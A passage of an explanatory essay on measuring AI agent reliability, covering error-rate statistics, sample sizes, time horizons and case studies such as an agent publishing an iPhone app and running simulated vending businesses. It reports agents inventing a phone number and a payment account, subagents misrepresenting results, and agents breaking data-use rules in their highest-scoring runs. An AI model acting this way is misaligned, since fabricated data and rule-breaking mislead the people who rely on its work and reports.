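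More likely, the metric does not measure collapse. Calls spread across three tools have an entropy of at most 1.585 bits, so an agent has to use at least four different tools in quick succession to exceed the threshold. A capable agent may do that while searching, reading, editing and testing. An agent that repeats one useless call has an entropy of zero, so the metric would miss a case like the simulated office worker that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

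Khanal and colleagues also argue that reliability falls faster than the compounding formula predicts, but their data do not establish this. Testing the claim requires assuming how much longer the harder tasks are. If tasks in the third category are four times as long as the shortest ones, Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, should have passed 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the longer ones. It passed only 22.2%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have passed 74% and passed 84.8%.

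At a fixed error rate per step, correlated errors cluster in fewer runs, so more runs have no errors. Correlation alone would therefore slow the decline in the share of error-free runs as runs get longer. For the decline to speed up, the first error would have to become more likely as a run goes on, or longer tasks would have to contain harder steps.

The second harness let agents save notes and inserted all of them into every later prompt. On the two longest categories, this lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. The notes used up steps and text in runs that already limited both, so the result is evidence against this design rather than against keeping notes in general.

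### Making the same task longer

Comparing short tasks with different, longer ones doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In their benchmark HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues instead lengthen existing tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as another permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in four settings, with three runs at each length.

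Success fell in all four, usually with a sharp drop after a certain point. On websites the drop came after very few additions, while agents working with operating systems and databases held up for longer. The steepest decline was in a simulation with two robot arms and three coloured cubes:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
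| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

Simple compounding probably doesn't explain this drop. For a constant error rate to take GPT-5-mini from 92.6% to 40.7%, the second-level tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as the first-level tasks. The added steps were probably harder, or depended on each other in ways the single steps did not. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks with three runs each, so the exact values are uncertain.

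The robot tasks are also a poor measure of state tracking. The model wrote a complete plan in advance, using commands to move, open and close the grippers, and the simulator then carried it out. If a cube ended up in the wrong place, the model could not detect it. The results therefore measure how well a model can plan several movements without seeing their effects.

In the web and operating-system settings, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. Some of these successes may have been lucky, so the model's success rate might have fallen on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

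Joining tasks can also lower the success rate, even if the agent never forgets anything. One combined web task asked for customers' opinions of a brush, the cost of the latest cancelled order and the cost of the latest pending order. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each part will complete all three only 51% of the time. To show that length itself lowers the success rate, evaluators would need to compare the rate on the joined task with the product of the rates on its parts.

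### Time horizons

METR summarises success on tasks of different lengths in a single number. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Evaluators time skilled people on most of the tasks, run the agent on each one, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time *T*:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = *a* − *b* ln(*T*)

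At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely, so the left side of the equation is zero and *T* is *e* raised to the power *a*/*b*. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If its errors had come at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes under the compounding formula. The gap is wider on long tasks. For a 16-hour task, a constant error rate would give GPT-5 a success rate below 1%, while a curve through the two published horizons gives about 17%.

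Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length could explain the gentler decline. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task may therefore be far from 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon as a measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

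The strongest current models, however, have no precise figure. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Too few of those tasks are very long to show where an agent's success rate falls to half. In METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

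Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming the straight-line relationship in the formula. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily beyond that. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

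The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. METR itself says agents do worse on messier tasks and that its horizons do not carry over directly to ordinary jobs.

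A time horizon cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. A run still counts as a success if the agent invented a function name and then corrected it, and a run that the agent accurately reported it could not finish counts as a failure.

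## How many tasks and runs an error rate needs

How much an error rate varies by chance depends mainly on the number of tasks and runs, and much less on the number of steps, even though the step count is usually the largest number in a report. If the invented team repeated its evaluation on twenty new tasks, it might find no state-tracking failures or it might find four, even with the same agent.

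### Tasks, runs and steps

An evaluation samples tasks from everything users might ask the agent to do, runs from the ways the agent might attempt each task, and steps from its behaviour within each run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool and works out how much the average score would vary between draws.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Suppose an evaluator runs each of *n* tasks *T* times. Let *B* be the variance of the true error rate between tasks, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. Then:

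variance of the measured rate = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nT*)

Running each task more times reduces only the second term. With twenty tasks, the first term stays at *B*/20 no matter how many times the agent repeats them, so the number of tasks limits how precisely you can estimate the error rate on new tasks. If you only want the error rate on those same twenty tasks, only the second term matters.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs by running coding agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Much of this variation remained at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness from the model's choice of words. In two such runs on the same bug, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The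 agent then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug.

One of these agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes through the benchmark. If each pass had used 500 newly drawn tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Averaging ten passes (5,000 runs) reduces the uncertainty in the agent's solve rate to about 0.5 points on these 500 tasks, but only to about 1.6 points on new tasks.

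### What twenty runs can rule out

Suppose an agent hallucinates in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs contain no hallucination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, evaluators look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For twenty runs, *p* is 13.9%, so an agent that hallucinated in almost one run in seven could, with some luck, have produced the hypothetical team's result.

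Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and the right side is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 15% for twenty runs, which is slightly too high, and 1% for 300 runs.

The two state-tracking failures in twenty runs need a two-sided interval. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, puts the lowest and highest rates reasonably compatible with that result at 1.2% and 31.7%, so the agent might lose track of state in one run in 80 or in almost one in three. If the true rate were 1.2%, two or more failures in twenty runs would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were 31.7%, two or fewer would have the same chance.

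Many evaluators use a simpler method based on the normal distribution, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly here:

| 95% interval | No errors in 20 runs | Two errors in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 1.2% to 31.7% |

When no errors are observed, the exact interval's upper end is 16.8% rather than 13.9% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side.

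Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for computing confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates and 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for rare errors. If an agent errs in 5% of runs, a set of twenty runs will contain no errors 36% of the time, and the normal interval will then contain only zero and miss the true rate.

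Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. The exact interval is still a good choice for a safety claim, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. None of these methods accounts for errors that readers miss. If the invented team's readers caught only half of the hallucinated runs, the upper bound of 13.9% would double to about 28%.

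### Why 3,000 steps are not 3,000 observations

The invented team could also report no hallucinations in 3,000 steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% of steps by the rule of three. Counting steps adds no information about runs, although this bound sounds much more impressive. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of hallucinating at each step, 13.9% of its 150-step runs would contain a hallucination, which is the bound the team already had.

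Errors can also cluster within a run, which makes the steps worth even less. Let *v* be the variance of the result for a single step, and *r* the average correlation between two steps in the same run. If the steps were independent, the total number of errors in a run of *m* steps would have a variance of *mv*. Correlation adds a term for every ordered pair of steps, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) of these:

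variance of the total = *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. With 150 steps per run and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45. The 3,000 steps therefore give as much information as about 355 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.8% of steps.

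Longer runs would hardly help. If each of the twenty runs had 1,500 steps, the 30,000 steps would still be equivalent to only about 395 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs would double the number of equivalent independent steps, from 355 to 710.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The team cannot check it with its own hallucination data, because runs without errors contain no information about how errors cluster. To check it, the team would need transcripts from an earlier evaluation in which the agent did hallucinate.

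### Tasks that resemble each other

Tasks can be correlated too, for example when several come from the same code repository. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within each group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so ignoring the grouping would have made the confidence interval a third as wide as it should have been.

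Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate a set of school maths problems affects a score's precision. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

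Coding tasks from the same repository are much less alike than maths problems from the same template. The correlation within repositories on SWE-bench Verified was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 within the maths templates. Even so, 40 coding tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. If the invented team's twenty tasks came from two repositories with a similar correlation, they would give about as much information as fifteen drawn at random.

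Evaluators cannot always correct for this afterwards. Qiu tried a standard correction that repeatedly resamples whole repositories. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. A single repository provides no evidence of how much repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other agents' earlier results, and ten past submissions were usually enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new agent.

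### Planning for a rare error

Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent ever deletes the wrong customer record, and would consider a rate of 1% of runs unacceptable. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error at that rate, it needs enough runs for 0.99ⁿ to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 independent runs. With twenty, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing the error. If its readers caught half of the errors, it would need 598 runs.

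Seeing an error once is not enough to estimate its rate precisely. One error in 299 runs gives an exact 95% confidence interval from less than 0.01% to almost 1.9%.

Comparing two agents takes more runs. Suppose one agent errs in 5% of runs and another in 10%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The number of runs for each agent is approximately:

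*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

This gives about 430 runs per agent. The 1.96 comes from the accepted rate of false alarms and the 0.84 from the desired power. The middle part is the sum of the two agents' variances. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

With twenty runs per agent, a comparison can detect only very large differences in error rate. If one agent made no errors, the other would need errors in at least five runs for the difference to be significant under a standard exact test.

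Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose both agents err on 3% of tasks, only the better one errs on another 2%, and only the worse one errs on another 7%. Their error rates are still 5% and 10%, but the evaluator needs about 275 tasks rather than 430. Pairing saves more runs when the agents err on the same tasks more often.

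Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test for such comparisons. It ignores the tasks on which both agents had the same result. If only the better agent erred on 6 tasks and only the worse one on 19, the test statistic is:

(|6 − 19| − 1)² / (6 + 19) = 5.76

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Bjarnason and colleagues find that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent at the typical level of variation. Each run is a complete pass through 500 tasks, so the evaluator would need 18,000 attempts per agent. This calculation covers only chance variation on those 500 tasks. In Miller's example, which also accounts for the choice of questions, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 independent questions, even with paired comparisons and no variation between answers.

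### More tasks or more repeats

For a fixed total number of runs, the second term of the variance formula, *W*/(*nT*), stays the same however the evaluator divides the runs among tasks. The first term, *B*/*n*, shrinks as the number of tasks grows. An evaluator can therefore best estimate performance on new tasks by using as many different tasks as possible and running each one once.

Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than they found in practice. When they ran agents up to 64 times on each question in two sets of research and assistant tasks, the correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Even at 0.30, using 100 tasks instead of ten would lower the standard error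 by 61% for the same total number of runs.

If the hypothetical team ran each of its twenty tasks five times, and the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4, so the 100 runs would give about as much information as 29 independent ones. Correlations could be much lower for rare errors than for task success. If an agent had the same 1% chance of hallucinating on every task, the correlation would be zero, and repeating a task would be as useful as adding a new one.

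Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting an accuracy improvement only if this correlation rises too. That advice is unsound because the correlation depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The agent with a uniform 1% error rate is highly consistent, yet it has the lowest possible correlation.

Repeats are more useful when two agents attempt the same tasks. Similar models tend to find the same problems hard, so comparing them task by task (pairing) removes much of the variation in difficulty. The remaining variation is mostly chance differences between attempts, which averaging reduces. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing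 plus averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Some evaluations run a single task many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. Scores usually varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination favoured the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time, and reliably detecting the differences between harnesses would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

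In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules about which data it could use, and these ten included the seven highest scores. An evaluator with only three runs would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no violation. But no number of these runs can establish how often agents break the rules on other tasks.

### Sample sizes in published evaluations

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons of agents, with nine models run on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But each result for a particular agent comes from far fewer runs. The leaderboard's benchmarks contain between 33 and 307 tasks, and an agent has rarely attempted the same task more than once, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues,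 2026).

The table compares some of these benchmarks with other evaluations. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on an agent's error rate if it made no errors in one run of each task, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Runs per task for each agent | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report | 20 | 1 | 13.9% |
| AssistantBench, on the leaderboard | 33 | Usually 1 | 8.7% |
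| τ-Bench Airline, on the leaderboard | 50 | Usually 1 | 5.8% |
| ShellBench | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
| GAIA, on the leaderboard | 165 | Usually 1 | 1.8% |
| Khanal and colleagues | 396 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 0.6% |

Most of these evaluations are too small to show that an error occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, and removing faulty tasks makes the samples even smaller. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the τ-Bench Airline tasks, which leaves 25. If an agent ran each of those once and made no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be 11.3%.

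Cost explains much of this. An evaluation cost $13 on average on the leaderboard's cheapest benchmark and over $450 on its most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. At the leaderboard's average cost per run, 299 runs would cost about $550. If each run cost as much as the experiment in which agents built a C compiler, 299 runs would cost about $6 million.

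More tasks also cannot remove uncertainty about the harness. Hardy and colleagues analysed how reliably the leaderboard ranks models, where reliability is the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With *n* tasks and *h* harnesses, they estimate it as:

reliability = *M* / [*M* + *I*/*n* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*nh*)]

Here *M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. *I* is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, *H* is the variance from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and *E* is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks *n* grows, *I*/*n* and *E*/(*nh*) shrink toward zero, but *H*/*h* does not. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks have two harnesses, and the others have three.

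The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Rankings of specific model-harness pairs were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings are therefore more reliable for a company that has already chosen its harness than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general. These figures are for task success, and rankings by hallucination rate could be more or less reliable.

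A larger sample does not correct faults in the evaluation software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three such faults on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them. Confidence intervals do not account for these errors, and adding tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

### Estimates from milestones

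When an event is too rare to observe directly, evaluators can divide the path to it into stages and measure each one separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using such stages, which they call milestones, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) for tasks that agents almost never complete.

Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent has a 5% chance of completing each. It will complete the whole task in one attempt out of 400 on average, so 100 full attempts would probably contain no successes. The evaluator can instead run the first stage 100 times, then start the agent 100 times from a point where the first stage is already complete. Each set should contain about five successes, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 0.25%. This estimate has about a tenth of the variance of one based on 100 full attempts and takes roughly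 the same amount of computing.

The method assumes that the agent must pass through every milestone in order, but an agent may skip one or find another route. Researchers who tested the method on ten tasks, with 100 attempts at each, found that it worked well when they counted only successes that followed the planned route. When they counted every correct final answer, the true success rate fell outside the method's interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method generally underestimated it.

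The estimated success rate also depends on where later stages start. On one task, the agent succeeded in 1% of full attempts, but the estimate was 0.1% when later stages started from the agent's own poor early work and 4.3% when the second stage started from a human-written solution.

Evaluators can use the same approach for rare hallucinations. Suppose an agent encounters a missing value in 10% of runs and invents a value in 5% of those cases. It then hallucinates in 0.5% of all runs, and an evaluator would need about 600 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing this once. With 100 runs, the evaluator could expect to find about ten missing-value situations, save them, and restart the agent twenty times from each. The 200 restarts should produce about ten hallucinations, but they provide less information than 200 independent observations because they come from only ten situations.

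This estimate would leave out hallucinations that begin in any other way, such as an agent inventing a result after a tool fails. For a dangerous capability or a hallucination, that bias makes the agent look safer than it is. A low estimate from milestones is therefore not enough to conclude that an error is rare, but a high one is a good reason to investigate.

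## What a single case study can show

The transcript of a single run can show that an error is possible, and a careful reader can usually reconstruct the events that led to it. Evaluators need many runs to estimate how often the error happens. Whether they can expect it on other tasks depends on how they chose the original task.

### Generalising from one case

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, disputes the common view that nobody can generalise from a single case. He relies partly on Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. One invented phone number likewise refutes the claim that an agent never invents data, but not the weaker claim that it rarely does, and most reliability claims are of the weaker kind.

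A well-chosen case can also support a prediction about other cases. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether working with organic solvents causes brain damage. It picked a workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling workplaces at random. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful sites probably had it too. Evaluators can choose tasks for agents in the same way. If an agent loses track of a file during a short task with clear notes, it will probably also do so in harder conditions. But if it succeeds at the easy task, evaluators can infer little about how it will do on harder ones.

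Reasoning from a single case works best when the same conditions always produce the same result. Flyvbjerg's example is a piece of lead and a feather, which always fall at the same speed in a vacuum. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so even a well-chosen case may be an unusual run.

Researchers can also misjudge their case. Flyvbjerg studied the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning seemed unusually strong there. If planning gave way to political power in Aalborg, it would presumably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, Flyvbjerg realised that the local chamber of commerce was also unusually powerful, so the inference failed.

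### Publishing an iPhone app

In the first CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the programming. Publishing an app involves security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can operate a browser and run for days. The agent had a virtual Mac and its own accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for human help would count against it.

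Setup took about eight hours of work and $50. The researchers then did two dry runs and fixed the faults these exposed in the harness. They stopped both runs before the submission stage to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, because the harness woke the agent every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent began handing these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

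People intervened five times, three times because of Apple's rules, such as a block on simulated clicks during two-factor authentication, and once because the harness crashed. The fifth intervention was the agent's fault. It could not find the Apple credentials the researchers had given it, so it asked for help. According to Kapoor and colleagues' essay version of the paper, a team member suggested reusing the earlier credentials. The agent searched its memory, found a working access key in the expected hidden location and resumed its checks.

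The other error was in Apple's form, where the agent entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found the number only when they later reviewed the logs.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the mislaid credentials to a failure in the agent's "tracking of state". This was a state-tracking error in the broad sense, because the agent acted as if it had no access when its earlier observations showed that it did. But there was no change for the agent to keep up with, so a test that separates remembering from updating would class the error as a failure of recall. The phone number was a hallucination under any definition that compares an action with the agent's instructions and observations, but not under one based only on the final outcome, because the app was published.

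The transcript shows what happened in both cases, but not why. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the agent may have invented the number because requests for help counted against it. This is plausible, but the agent did ask for help with the credentials under the same instructions. To test the explanation, they would need to compare runs with and without the warning.

### Why two errors do not make a rate

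With only one run, the researchers' estimate that 100% of runs contain an error would have an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. An error rate per step would be even less meaningful because, as with the agent that renamed its account, it would depend mainly on how long the agent waited. If the harness had woken the agent every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default, instead of every five, the same two errors would have made the error rate per check six times as high.

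The number of errors is also uncertain. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent's store screenshot has visible formatting faults. Counting these gives a total of four errors, while counting only avoidable human interventions gives one.

The run shows that an agent could get an app through Apple's review almost unaided. Kapoor and colleagues considered this important enough to warn Apple four weeks before publishing. A spammer who can submit thousands of apps does not need a high success rate, so a single success was a good reason for the warning. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run does not show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

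### Two research projects

In the second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They asked authors from the original papers to grade the results as conference submissions, a method they call shadow evaluation. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw for up to six days, with $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for experiments.

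The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early and settled for weak negative results. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls.

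Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases where subagents invented or misrepresented results. The directing agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five, so they appear in the transcripts but not in the final papers.

Both agents also ignored instructions more often as their runs went on, and both exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to information lost when the harness condensed the history. But they also had to add automatic resets because of a bug in OpenClaw, and each reset removed some of what the agent had accumulated. There were 14 resets in the detector run and five in the other. They argue that the resets made little difference, since the two runs failed in similar ways. This is weak evidence, because both runs had resets.

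A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, is more informative. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing original. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused, whereas the earlier agents had worked for most of the six days and spent less than half of the money. The repeat therefore supports the claim that agents budget poorly, but not the narrower claim that they underspend. It is a poor test of whether agents forget instructions, because the agent reread them on every turn.

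Failure in a case study is also weaker evidence than success. The published app proves that an agent could publish one, but these models might still be able to produce good research despite the two rejected papers. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

### From a mechanism to a count

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic, it told customers for a time to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. Like the phone number, this was an invented detail in an otherwise real transaction. Neither case shows how common such inventions are, but larger studies can look for them. Pysklo and colleagues, for example, counted made-up IDs among the parameter errors in their workplace tasks.

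Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, had already studied a similar business in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model five runs, each starting with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once, but its worst run ended at $476. A reader who saw only one transcript could have judged the model an excellent manager or a hopeless one, depending on the run.

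Backlund and Petersson read the transcripts and found that runs usually failed in the same way:

1. A supplier's email gave the expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day.
3. It told a subagent to restock the machine, and the subagent reported an error.
4. Instead of waiting, the agent tried to solve an imaginary crisis.

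In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also mistook expected deliveries for completed ones, so the problem was not limited to one developer's models.

Agents might also have failed because their memory filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. But that figure comes from just nine models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to 0.81. Their other evidence against the memory explanation is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

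The delivery mistake is specific enough for a later study to count. Evaluators could count attempts to restock goods still in transit and divide by the number of deliveries due. This rate would depend on the simulator. If goods always arrived overnight, an agent that confused expected deliveries with completed ones would rarely fail to restock as a result.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a similar simulator, where one agent manages 20 machines for 180 days. Deliveries arrive before the agent starts work each day, and a daily report lists the goods in transit. Agents still had trouble choosing feasible actions and managing the stock they had ordered, and four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program. The difficulty with inventory is therefore not limited to the trap in *Vending-Bench*. But poor pricing or product choice can also reduce profits,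 so the comparison with the program does not measure state tracking.

### Hidden attempts and other objections

A published success may be one of many attempts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with AI-written papers, because a developer can submit many to conferences and report only the acceptances. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A reader who hears only about that success cannot distinguish this agent from one that succeeds every time. The success still shows that the task is possible, but it cannot be used to estimate reliability when the failures are unreported.

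Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that readers can infer little about a typical attempt from a single success. They recommend also reporting, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Both CRUX papers disclose their preliminary runs, which readers can't count on a promotional demonstration to do.

Evaluators also choose the task, and they may notice mainly what they expect to see. Flyvbjerg replies that every research method has this problem, and that researchers who study a case closely often report having to abandon their original views. Those reports are not strong evidence, because researchers who failed to notice their own bias would have nothing to report.

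The CRUX team took more concrete precautions. Before sharing any results from the second study, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators about what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The team also disclosed that some of its core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. This helps readers look for bias in how the team chose tasks and interpreted failures, but it does not remove that bias.

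Another objection is that the researchers improve the harness and help the agent during the run. Kapoor and colleagues reply that they want to know the best an agent can do, and that a CAPTCHA or a crash should not hide this. In the second study, the team made only changes that would be useful for machine-learning research in general. These are good answers for a test of capability, but when measuring an error rate, every repair or hint can remove a failure that an ordinary user would have experienced. The agent that mislaid its credentials might have recovered by itself or stopped checking, and the team's suggestion makes it impossible to know which.

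Real environments also change. Apple can revise its forms, and new solutions appear online for agents to look up, so a repeat one year later would be a different test. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of realism. They also admit that their reading of the logs is incomplete. They publish the logs so that other people can check the findings and search for missed errors, even though the run can't be repeated. For future runs, they recommend a second agent that watches for problems as they happen, since finding an invented phone number afterwards is too late to stop the submission.

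They advise against using such case studies to rank agents, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. In *Vending-Bench*, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was more than twice o3-mini's $907, but its worst run ended far below $907. With one run each, o3-mini could easily have come out ahead. Human help makes a ranking even less reliable, since two agents will rarely need the same help at the same point.

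### Making cases add up

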